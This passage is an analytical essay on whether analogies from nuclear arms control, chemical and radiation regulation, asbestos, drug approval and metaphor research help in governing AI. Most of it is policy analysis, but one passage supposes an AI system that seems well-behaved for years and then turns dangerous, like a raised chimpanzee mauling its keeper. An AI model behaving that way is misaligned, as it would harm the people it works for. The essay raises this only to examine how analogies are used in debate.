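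The Baruch Plan's failure isn't a reason to predict that Beijing will refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe give several causes for the failure, including excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. If domestic politics was the main cause, a fairer plan might have failed as well. Historians can't test this, because they have only the one case.

The debate over an "IAEA for AI" shows how researchers can learn from a flawed comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to nuclear material, and in 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar body to oversee superintelligence. Most analyses that Hatz reviewed stress the problems with this idea. Unlike nuclear material, software is intangible, changes quickly and is hard to monitor. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules, and governments don't share the kind of alarm about AI that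 followed Hiroshima.

These objections raise the useful question of what an AI inspector could count instead of uranium. Sastry and colleagues suggest advanced computer chips, because chips are physical objects and few companies can supply them. Baker thinks that checking compliance with AI treaties might be about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on hardware. But Sastry and colleagues caution that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the model can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear counterpart. The nuclear comparison helps identify what to inspect, but whether governments can control AI through chips depends on facts about the chip industry.

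### The forever-chemicals comparison

The fullest attempt to learn from toxicology in this way is *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which Miranda Bogen published in her newsletter, Elicitation, in mid-2026. Bogen works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties non-profit. In an earlier issue, *Asking the right questions*, she describes arguing in her previous job at Meta against systems she knew would cause harm, and seeing them ship anyway.

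Bogen thinks anyone who offers an analogy for AI is also taking a side on who should control it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want arms control and a small group of experts with security clearance. A comparison with electricity favours investment and few restrictions, and one with social media favours rules about content. Her own analogy, with environmental health regulation, also takes a side, since that field gives a large role to public scientists, regulators and the people exposed, and she wants all of them to have more say over AI.

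She begins with the problems with the older system. Until the late 1960s, American regulators concentrated on acute poisoning, which appears within days or weeks. Then chemists learned to detect substances at parts per million and later parts per billion, while other scientists found signs that low doses might cause cancer or reproductive harm. This was especially awkward because the Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, forbade regulators to approve any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the FDA used it to ban artificial sweeteners, critics complained that the rats in the studies had received unrealistic doses. Public health advocates answered that better measurement was revealing harms that already existed. Agencies published wildly different estimates from the same studies, and both industry and public interest groups sued. These disputes led Congress to ask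 for the Red Book.

The Delaney Clause went straight from hazard identification to a ban, regardless of how much of the additive people ate. AI developers' safety frameworks leave out much the same steps. Suppose a law prohibited the release of any model that gave any help towards making a biological weapon. As tests improved, testers would find traces of help in almost every model, since even a chemistry textbook offers some. The law would become stricter every year without a new vote. The history of food additives doesn't show how much help lawmakers should tolerate, but it suggests they should consider how their rule would work if tests became a thousand times more sensitive.

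Bogen's next lesson concerns harms that accumulate. People notice when a hiring system rejects a candidate outright, but the damage is much harder to see when the system always ranks certain candidates slightly lower, because it is spread over many applications. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. No single applicant could tell, but over 100,000 applications the group would lose about 1,000 interviews. Radiation scientists have much the same problem. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer in their lifetime, and as the radiation researcher David Brenner explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), this makes it very hard to see the small increase that a low dose might cause.

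For such cases, Bogen suggests studying toxic tort law, in which courts have had to decide when to presume that an exposure caused an illness and who must prove otherwise. However, investigators of a hiring system can submit the same application twice with one detail changed, whereas cancer researchers cannot observe the same population both with and without exposure to radiation. So the question about hidden, cumulative harm applies well to AI, but the statistical methods that epidemiologists developed to answer it may be unnecessary.

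The comparison with PFAS is mainly a warning about who holds the evidence. According to LPE Project's *How Environmental Law Created a World Awash in Toxins*, company documents uncovered by lawsuits and journalists show that the manufacturers DuPont and 3M had known about potential health problems for some fifty years. Bogen expects AI companies to have similar reasons to withhold their findings. But outsiders can test a released model themselves, so its abilities should be harder to conceal than the toxicity of an obscure industrial chemical. The warning applies best to the company's records of customer use and its pre-release test results, which outsiders usually can't see.

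Bogen also wants AI policy to keep risk assessment separate from risk management, so that companies and governments have to state openly how much risk they are accepting on other people's behalf. But she doesn't present the older field as a success. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought risk assessment made things needlessly complicated, and that ever finer calculations could become a permanent excuse for not acting on obvious harms. Peter Sandman, an expert on risk communication, proposed that risk is "hazard + outrage". In his view, experts focus on how severe and how likely a harm is, while the public focuses on what makes it angry. He thought regulators who ignore that anger lose people's trust and eventually can't make use of their numbers. He still considered quantitative assessment the best tool for judging the size of a hazard.

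Bogen sees this as a reason to take more seriously the harms that already upset people, such as AI companions aimed at children and fabricated intimate images. She worries that unsolved problems in measuring the most advanced systems distract attention from simpler systems whose effects researchers could measure now. But she adds that outrage can also draw resources away from harms with better evidence. These doubts give some support to the intermediate view, because anyone who adopts the whole procedure takes on a dispute about whether it helps.

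Bogen concedes that AI differs from the source fields in several ways. The set of chemicals to regulate is "reasonably finite" and the physics of radiation doesn't change, while the number of AI models keeps growing and a small modification can alter how safe a model is. Limits on systems that produce text and images can also restrict free expression, unlike limits on industrial solvents. "Reasonably finite" is generous for a field with more than five million known substances in 1983, but the underlying point is sound. A study of benzene is still useful ten years later because benzene doesn't change, whereas a test of an AI model may be out of date after the next update. This is a serious problem for borrowing toxicologists' procedures, but it is hardly a problem for asking who holds the evidence.

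### Did changing the default change the outcome?

Bogen's sharpest warning is that whoever controls the default assumptions can control the conclusions without making an openly political claim. Her main example is the linear no-threshold model of radiation. She says President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to replace it within eighteen months with "determinate radiation limits", meaning limits based on a threshold.

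The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) is weaker than that. It does say, citing no studies, that models without a safe threshold "lack sound scientific basis", but it tells the commission to "reconsider" its reliance on the linear model and to "consider adopting" determinate limits. The eighteen-month deadline is for finishing a revision of all the commission's regulations.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its answer, a proposed rule titled *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. According to the proposal, the commission adopted the linear model in 1991 as a matter of policy. Studies had shown more cancer at high doses but had not settled what happens at very low ones, so the commission decided to assume there was no threshold until there was convincing evidence of one. It refused three petitions to drop the model in 2021, and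 the new proposal keeps it. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission concluded that the scientific evidence did not support a clear dose threshold below which radiation is safe.

The commission proposes to abolish the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. This duty applies even to doses below the legal limit, which for a worker is ordinarily 5 rem a year. If a plant exposes its workers to 4 rem and could cheaply reduce this to 1, it should do so under ALARA, and on the linear model their added risk of cancer falls by three quarters. The limit alone would not require this reduction, because both doses comply with it. The commission would replace the duty with a "graded approach" to doses below the limit, which it describes as less subjective.

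Ho Nieh, who chairs the commission, compared ALARA to a law that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and then tells drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can, Texas Public Radio reports. The commission says plants have varied widely in how much they spend to reduce exposure, and it expects the whole package of changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said the commission was right about the science, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). He objects that workers and the public could now receive higher doses so that companies can save money. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

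Bogen was right about the political pressure, but the default has so far survived it. The commission left its assessment of the risk much as it was and proposed changing what companies must do about it. Industry's position was also more mixed than her account suggests. McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants the United States to lead in nuclear energy, supported keeping the linear model. For AI, this suggests a somewhat different warning from Bogen's. People who protect only the methods for measuring risk may miss a change in the response to it, as when Anthropic kept grading its models but dropped its promise to pause.

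Her second example fits her warning better. According to Bogen, the EPA's deputy administrator told staff in an internal memo to stop using the Integrated Risk Information System, which had produced the government's authoritative assessments of individual chemicals for nearly forty years. The agency's policy offices would assess chemicals themselves. Chris Frey, who led the EPA's research arm under President Biden, objected that this would let decisions determine the science. The Red Book's committee had not demanded separate organisations for assessors and managers, so the move alone doesn't breach its advice. It would if the policy offices chose their assumptions to suit the rules they wanted.

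### Asbestos

Bogen mentions an earlier comparison by Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. In HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*, he told an audience at Harvard Medical School that he thinks of machine learning as a kind of asbestos, because it turns up everywhere although nobody explicitly installed it. He expanded on this in the Berkman Klein Center's *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?* (2020), where he said that companies build machine learning into other products, so people don't know they are using it. He added that it spreads because it seems to work so well, that it is hard to remove, and that it may do serious harm now and later.

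The obvious lesson from asbestos is to keep a record of where the material goes. A hospital with such a record for its software can find every product that relies on a faulty model. The lesson depends only on buyers often not knowing what a product contains, not on any similarity between code and mineral fibres. Not knowing is less common with chatbots, which people open deliberately, than with the software Zittrain had in mind in 2020. Removal also depends on how the company supplies the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, which no asbestos manufacturer could do. Zittrain's comparison is much closer when the company has let people download the model.

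Zittrain has also compared machine learning with drugs. Aspirin was in use from the late nineteenth century, but scientists could not explain how it worked until the late twentieth. He uses the term "intellectual debt" for the drawbacks of relying on answers that nobody can explain. The disanalogy strengthens this warning, because developers may replace an AI model long before anyone has understood it, whereas aspirin stayed the same while scientists studied it.

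### Can a comparison like this fail?

Hatz writes that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is an important lesson. But this may mean that no analogy can fail. If a similarity is a reason to copy a policy, and a difference counts as a lesson, one could compare AI with anything. For example, beekeepers can open a hive and look inside, but regulators can't easily do this with an AI model, so regulators need better access. That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with beekeeping.

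The best reply is that comparisons lead people to make claims, and those claims can be wrong. Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson from the Baruch Plan would lose its basis if Soviet archives showed that Stalin would have refused any plan, however fair. The PFAS warning would not apply if AI companies published whatever they found. There is already a partial counterexample to Bogen's warning about default assumptions, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to keep its default and instead relax what companies must do.

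Pointing out how AI differs from another technology is useful only when someone might otherwise overlook the difference. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a body like the IAEA, so it was useful to explain why inspectors would find software harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz similarly argues that researchers should keep examining the nuclear analogy because policymakers already use it. That is a good reason to examine it, but it would apply equally to a popular analogy that was thoroughly misleading.

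This reply works less well for the third of Hatz's uses, widening the range of policies that people discuss. Researchers cite the Baruch Plan both as a warning about ambitious proposals and as a precedent for them, and its failure counts only against its use as a precedent. The plan shows that serious people once considered international control, but it provides no evidence that such control would work for AI. A proposal that people consider because of this precedent still has to be judged on other grounds.

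Stopping at questions is also difficult in practice. Someone who asks whether AI companies are withholding evidence of harm will soon want a rule requiring disclosure, and will then have to decide what companies must report, to whom and how quickly. Drug regulators have had to make the same decisions, so their choices are worth studying. But a reporting rule that suits drug side effects may not suit AI, and the PFAS story that prompted the question can't show whether it does.

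## The case against reasoning from other technologies

Some people distrust these comparisons altogether, partly because they expect policymakers to use them to justify familiar remedies, not just to raise questions. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from a free-market think tank, gives an example from the early days of the car. Regulations in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each vehicle, which warned bystanders and kept the car to walking pace. Regulators knew that carriage horses sometimes bolted, and that speed made this more likely, so they guarded against runaway cars. But a trained driver had more control over a car than a coachman had over a horse, and the car's main advantage was that it could go faster than a horse.

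Objections to borrowing from other technologies to assess AI's risks concern the tools, AI as a product, or how people choose comparisons or respond to them. An objection to borrowing a number may not apply to borrowing a warning, so it helps to ask how much each objection rules out.

### Borrowed tools and their baggage

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues against borrowing too readily from other fields in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She observes that American and European lawmakers have converged on risk regulation, meaning laws that measure and reduce a technology's harms but largely accept what remains in return for its benefits. They took these tools from fields such as environmental law and product safety. In her view, they also took on "policy baggage", the problems the tools had already caused in those fields.

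One problem is that risk regulators usually assume people will use the technology and so try to fix it, a tendency the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist". For example, some software predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, and judges can consult it in sentencing. A risk assessor would check how often the software is wrong and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group. The assessor would probably not ask whether judges should sentence people on the basis of statistics about other people, which is a political question that more accurate software wouldn't answer.

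Risk regulation also works best on harms that someone can count. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Leaving a risk out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. With AI, regulators can count car crashes, wrong doses of medicine and cases of identity theft, but not losses of dignity or autonomy. The EU's draft AI Act nevertheless required providers to test high-risk systems against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone would do that for dignity.

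Fairness is a harder case, because the many ways to measure it conflict. Some lawyers think the law against discrimination requires treating everyone the same, while others think it requires undoing existing disadvantages. An engineer who picks a fairness metric takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it a "science charade" when experts present policy decisions as technical ones. She was writing about toxic chemicals, and Kaminski gives the toxicologists' factor of 100 as an example of such a decision.

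Adding up harms across a population can hide the people who suffer most. Suppose a welfare agency's new software corrects 10,000 small underpayments a year and wrongly cuts off 50 families. This may look like an improvement overall, even though the 50 families have no income. Risk regulation often doesn't compensate the people harmed. An injured person who sues can recover damages, and the lawsuit also alerts regulators to a problem. Borrowing an approval system could take that remedy away. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices barred injury claims under state law. Anyone who proposes device-style approval for AI should say whether it would have the same effect.

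Kaminski thinks risk regulation may in many ways fit AI well enough, and she doesn't conclude that governments should stop using it. In a shorter Lawfare piece, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she explains that it is attractive because AI harms are difficult to handle through lawsuits. The harms are often systemic, they happen at scale, they are hard to trace to a cause, and some lie in the future.

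Much of the baggage also belongs to particular versions of risk regulation, of which Kaminski distinguishes at least four. The first is a heavily quantitative kind that American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s. The second, which includes US environmental impact statements, is meant to let the public oversee a decision. British regulators use the third to decide where to focus their effort according to the risks, and companies use the fourth to manage their own affairs. The FDA's rules for medicines and the licensing of nuclear reactors ban a product until it seems safe enough to the regulator, so the criticism that risk regulation takes a technology's use for granted applies less to them. A legislature can add a right to compensation to any of the four versions.

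AEI fears that borrowed caution will hold back a useful technology, while Kaminski fears the opposite, that borrowed tools will let a harmful one through. Both could be right, because they have different tools in mind, but then the problem is those tools, not borrowing itself. Kaminski's argument is a serious objection to borrowing numbers and procedures that depend on counting, but not to borrowing warnings, which she did herself by studying how the regulation of chemicals and nuclear power went wrong.

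### What drug approval takes for granted

The most popular proposal for borrowing, an FDA for AI, has attracted the most specific objections. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine what such a system needs to work. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A company tests more carefully when a veto depends on the results. Drug makers also earn the most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

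A drug regulator has several advantages. It regulates molecules, so it can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took the same substance. It knows where to look for harm, since many drugs strain the liver and researchers have measured such damage for decades. It can tell when drugs are being tested, because companies must register drugs under study and the trials take place in clinics and hospitals that have their own overseers. Secretly selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is difficult, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

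Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold for frontier AI. A business that buys access to a model may train it further or connect it to other software, and the result can behave quite differently. It isn't clear when such changes create a new product that needs its own approval. If one version causes harm, the regulator can't easily tell which other versions have the same fault. The business that made the changes may lack both the staff and the inside knowledge to test them properly. Some developers could also escape notice, although this is harder because frontier models require huge amounts of computing power.

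Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. Testers often look for dangerous behaviour by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but they can only try what they have thought of. They compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which nobody tested a severe enough fall in house prices. Banks are also much easier to watch than AI developers. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers.

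*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why some kinds of AI suit approval much better than others. A developer builds a predictive system for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. To test it, the developer holds back some old loans from the training data and checks the system's predictions against what the borrowers did. The test has a clear target, covers the kind of input the system will receive in use, and can be repeated by others. A generative system, such as the model behind a chatbot, learns from a broad exercise such as filling in missing words, and has no particular job to be tested on. Evaluators instead measure general abilities such as reasoning, which often have little connection with how well the system performs a real task.

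Generative systems also raise legal questions that predictive ones mostly didn't, about copyright, defamation and help with weapons, and each of these areas has its own experts and practices. More companies help make the final product, so blame is harder to assign. If a car crashes because of a faulty brake, a court can usually separate the brake from the rest of the car, but once a company has retrained a model for its own purposes, nobody can separate its contribution from the original developer's.

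Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating what people use AI for, and how it affects others, instead of the models themselves. They would allow rules based on technical features, such as the amount of computing power used in training, only if rules about uses are impractical, the technical rules' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself.

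They support this with an example from gene technology. The EU's law on genetically modified crops covers a particular technique, recombinant DNA. Seed companies responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which the law treated differently, although the resulting crops may be at least as risky. Borrowing the process trigger from Australian gene technology law could create a similar problem for AI. If a rule applied to all training runs above a certain size, developers would have a reason to look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller runs.

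*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues against requiring approval, on the grounds that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy and that large companies can afford lawyers and delays while start-ups and universities can't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the United States may already have an FDA for AI in practice. It complains that in 2026 the government kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks and OpenAI delayed a release at the reported request of the White House, yet outsiders don't know what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Both sources are advocates with a settled view of regulation, but the complaint about missing standards agrees with Carpenter and Ezell's analysis. The FDA has both the power to refuse a product and standards for approving one, so a regulator with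 only the power to refuse has borrowed only part of the FDA's system.

The best reply is that drug regulators didn't start with these advantages either. A 1906 law let the federal government remove a bad medicine from the market, but not stop most medicines from reaching it. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962, while pharmacologists and statisticians were still working out how to run a good trial. Drug approval is also less complete in practice than its admirers suggest. Companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not proved that approval of AI is impossible. Lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, might produce the knowledge that approval needs. AI Now Institute's *Lessons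 from the FDA for AI* (2024) likewise draws lessons from the agency about regulating before sale but does not treat it as a road map.

However, drug regulators learned partly from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that disasters are a bad way to learn about harms that would be hard to recover from. So the reply works for ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, but is weakest for catastrophes, the usual reason for wanting to require approval.

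Another reply is to borrow a different kind of regulation. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), accept most of the objection. They point out that a rule covers a class of things and works well when the members of the class are alike and stay that way. Regulators can still test a braking system that uses AI in the same way as any other braking system, but a single test for all uses of a chatbot is unrealistic. They recommend management-based regulation, an approach known from other contexts, in which the law requires each company to run its own system for monitoring and controlling its risks. This suits a changing product because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what will go wrong. But it leaves companies with much of the discretion over their own testing that Behrens and Özcan object to.

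This objection is strong against using drug-approval methods for general-purpose models, at least for now, but it has little force against using them for software with one job, such as the program that finds veins. It also doesn't rule out placing the burden of proof on developers, as advocates of approval want, because a government can require developers to produce the evidence while the tests are still poor. But the worse the tests are, the more products such a rule keeps off the market for no good reason.

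### Choosing the comparison to fit the conclusion

The objections so far concern methods, but another concerns the use of analogies as evidence. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates this kind of argument with cigarettes: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. The argument is only as strong as the claim that AI and cigarettes are alike in the respects that justify regulating cigarettes. The post warns that audiences can mistake an illustration for support, and refers readers to Matthew Barnett for more on this.

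Critics object that the choice of analogy determines the conclusion, yet the people who draw these analogies seldom defend their choice. For example, someone might compare training an AI system to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem affectionate for years and then maul its keeper. They could equally have chosen a golden retriever, which people also raise. The chimpanzee shows that a well-treated creature can turn dangerous, so the comparison is a reasonable way to explain the worry, but it is not evidence that AI systems are likely to turn dangerous. Critics would prefer people to argue directly from how AI systems work and how developers train them.

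Estimating likelihood from analogies requires collecting all the relevant cases, not just the memorable ones. Suppose experts had called 40 new technologies dangerous, and six of them had caused a disaster. Without saying anything false, a speaker could frighten an audience by describing three of the six or reassure it by describing three of the other 34. Either way, the audience would not learn that the rate was 15 percent. Arguments about governance have the same weakness. Behrens and Özcan chose industries that manage risk well, while people who bring up PFAS have chosen one of the worst failures of chemical regulation.

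A comparison can also be right in one respect and mislead in another. Critics of language models have called them "stochastic parrots", because they put words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) accepts that developers train the models to reproduce patterns in text, but denies that this describes everything the models can do. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that biology has mandatory standards for reporting and tracking disease, well-known bodies that receive the reports, and rules for handling pathogens that largely work when people follow them, while AI has far less of this. Someone who hears that AI is like a dangerous microbe may find it frightening, but may also assume that it is subject to similar oversight.

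Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that lawmakers fall into an "analogy trap" when they classify AI as something they already have rules for. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats AI systems sometimes as products that need certifying, sometimes as infrastructure, and sometimes as intermediaries that must disclose information. American authorities likewise treat Bitcoin and other digital currencies as property for tax purposes, as commodities in one area of financial regulation, and sometimes as securities in another. Each classification leaves something out. Data protection law lets a person challenge a decision about herself, but it offers little to people who think AI systems are changing public debate as a whole.

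Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They claim only that such systems make important decisions on a large scale with little human involvement, not that they are conscious or deserve rights. They then use the constitutional separation of powers to work out how the four actors could check one another.

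Applying constitutional checks to AI is also an analogy, and a demanding one. Those checks work on officials who can lose a vote, a court case or their job, and it is unclear what would have that effect on software. If a bank's program refuses a loan, calling the program an actor might make it harder to hold the bank responsible. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that policymakers normally learn by analogy, and often do it well, but their own proposal suggests that people who give up one set of comparisons will soon adopt another. Coglianese and Crum likewise replace one metaphor with another. They object to "guardrails" because the word suggests fixed barriers that need no attention once in place, and they recommend "leashes" because somebody has to hold a leash.

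When critics say that analogies are chosen selectively, defenders can fairly reply that everyone accepts some analogies and rejects others, and that this is reasonable if the accepted ones are more apt. A critic has to do more than point out a rival comparison. One practical suggestion is to present analogies in pairs, such as dogs and tame chimpanzees, and say where AI lies between them. Dogs are gentle partly because people have bred them for it over thousands of years, whereas a tame chimpanzee was raised by humans but does not come from a line bred for gentleness. The disagreement then becomes whether training shapes an AI system as deeply as breeding shapes a dog, which researchers can investigate. Collecting a complete set of cases also helps, but somebody still has to decide which technologies belong in it.

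The objection that people choose analogies selectively is strongest against analogies that predict how AI systems will behave. It is weaker against borrowed procedures, because a procedure can work even if people chose it for a bad reason. For example, a government that copies incident reporting from aviation merely because its ministers admire aviation can check after two years whether the reports have revealed any faults. Default assumptions and uncertainty factors seldom allow such a check, so a badly chosen one may go unnoticed for a long time.

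### Do metaphors change people's minds?

Some critics say that a comparison influences people without their noticing, even when it is a poor one. Psychologists have tested this claim, though mostly on topics other than AI.

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports five experiments on how people think about crime. In the first, 485 students read a short report about a fictional city where murders had risen from 330 to over 500 a year. Half read a version that began by calling crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one with the same statistics that called crime a virus infecting the city. Students who read about a beast were more likely to recommend catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus were more likely to recommend dealing with causes such as poverty and poor education. These recommendations matched what 28 other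 people had said about real beasts and viruses, which was that they would hunt down the beast but find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

The other experiments, run online, tested how the effect worked. In one with 347 participants, changing one word from "beast" to "virus" was enough to produce a difference. In another, 312 people gave a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report that contained neither. There was no difference, so encountering the word was not enough. Another 185 people chose which aspect of Addison's problem to investigate further, and tended to pick one that suited the metaphor they had read. But when 190 participants read the metaphor in the last sentence instead of the first, it had no effect on their choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the information that follows it.

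Participants usually said that the statistics, which were the same for everyone, had influenced them most. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also report that a single metaphor could make a bigger difference to people's opinions than whether they were Democrats or Republicans.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) questioned the findings of the original experiments, which had no neutral version for comparison and had not measured what participants thought beforehand. The version of the report with a one-word metaphor also said that the city had been "in good shape" until its "defense systems" weakened, which could prolong the effect of either metaphor. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a problem, and wrote others without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked for participants' views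 before and after reading.

They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read. Their first three experiments had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that a good chance of finding a small effect required at least 967 participants, and they made the fourth experiment large enough to look for one.

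Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They found that people no longer understood the answer about neighbourhood watch schemes as they had in 2011, although the earlier analysis had counted it as enforcement. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found an effect of the metaphor once they accounted for people's existing attitudes to crime. They may be right, but researchers who can reclassify answers and adjust for attitudes after a failed replication have more ways of finding an effect, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. Probably, one word sometimes shifts opinions, but only slightly or under conditions nobody has identified.

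The implications for AI are even less clear. *From tools to thieves* (2025) is a large study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, which can reveal attitudes people find hard to state. But someone who calls AI a thief may already dislike it, so a survey of metaphors can't show that the metaphors caused the attitudes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants give their views before and after reading a packet of material about either language models or recommendation systems. Some packets describe the system in human terms, others avoid this, and one further group reads articles about severe risks to society. Measuring opinion beforehand meets one of Steen and colleagues' criticisms. However, the experiment varies how human AI sounds, not which older technology people compare it with, so its results could not settle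 whether comparisons with reactors or medicines distort policy.

The results of the crime experiments also may not apply directly to regulators. Participants in the online studies spent five or six minutes on the task, heard no opposing view and had nothing at stake, whereas people who write laws argue about them for months. An influential metaphor also isn't necessarily misleading. If crime really does spread from person to person, the virus metaphor directs readers to something true, but the worry is that the beast metaphor would have influenced them just as much.

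Unlike the other objections, this one counts most against borrowed words and warnings, which need to be vivid to have any effect. It hardly applies to borrowed numbers, because a regulator who divided some measure of an AI system's ability by 100 would be making a mistake however soberly the idea had been proposed. The experiments suggest that presenting the evidence before the comparison is an easy precaution, although this rests mainly on a single experiment with 190 people.

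### Doing without precedents

Reasoning about AI only on its own terms still requires assumptions. A government that ignores the analogies with drugs and chemicals has to decide what developers may do while evidence is missing. If it lets them release their models until someone proves harm, it has adopted a default assumption, much like the old one that a chemical without studies poses no risk.

Forecasts have the same difficulty. A forecaster who extends a trend in AI abilities by three years must assume that it will continue, and usually bases that assumption partly on similar trends having continued before. Even a detailed study of how today's models behave is evidence about future models only if the two are alike in the relevant respects. This inference is better than one from asbestos to AI, because today's models and future models are much more alike, but it is the same kind of inference.

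Claiming that AI is unprecedented also rules out arguments that people on both sides may want to use. If AI is too different from earlier technologies for their safety records to be reassuring, then their disasters are not a reason for alarm either. People who fear AI could no longer cite the history of PFAS, and those who fear regulation could no longer cite the British law that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of early motor vehicles.

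Borrowing rules does have one practical advantage, which is that people can look up how those rules went wrong. Kaminski could list the defects of risk regulation because other fields had used it for decades. A rule designed from scratch for AI will also have defects, but regulators will have to discover them while the rule is in force.

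## What makes a parallel informative

People who argue over analogies mostly agree that two things must be alike in the respects that matter, but they disagree about which respects those are. Critics of the comparison between AI and chemicals point out that an AI model has no molecules, while defenders reply that AI companies, like chemical companies, make money from products whose effects they know better than anyone else. Both are right, and they can't settle which similarities matter until they say what the comparison should prove. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in physics, medicine and mathematics, where researchers can often check afterwards whether an analogy was good.

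### Why counting similarities doesn't work

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. When people borrow risk-assessment methods from toxicology for AI, toxicology is the source and AI is the target.

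In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was looking for drugs to relieve spasms among synthetic compounds chemically similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. The philosopher Thomas Reid had reasoned in the same way in 1785. He argued that the other planets orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on their axes as the earth does, so living creatures may inhabit them too.

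"Plausibly" can mean that the conclusion has become more probable, or only that it now deserves investigation. Schaumann needed only the weaker sense, since he could run the tests. The same is largely true of a researcher who takes a warning from the history of PFAS. A regulator who sets a legal limit with a borrowed number needs the stronger sense, because people will rely on the limit whether or not anyone checks the number. Reid's readers disagreed in a similar way. Susan Stebbing thought his argument reasonable because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets that some unknown difference might be decisive.

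Counting similarities is a bad way to judge such arguments, because some similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion and others count against it. It did work for Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed objects attract the electrical fluid, so he proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning too, and they do. But consider the argument that simple life perhaps exists on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, yet the ancient planet is the better place to expect life, because the cold that Mars now shares with Antarctica makes life harder.

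A similar structure isn't enough to make a parallel informative either. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, AI can be compared with chemicals even though it has no molecules. But "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, which is no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do.

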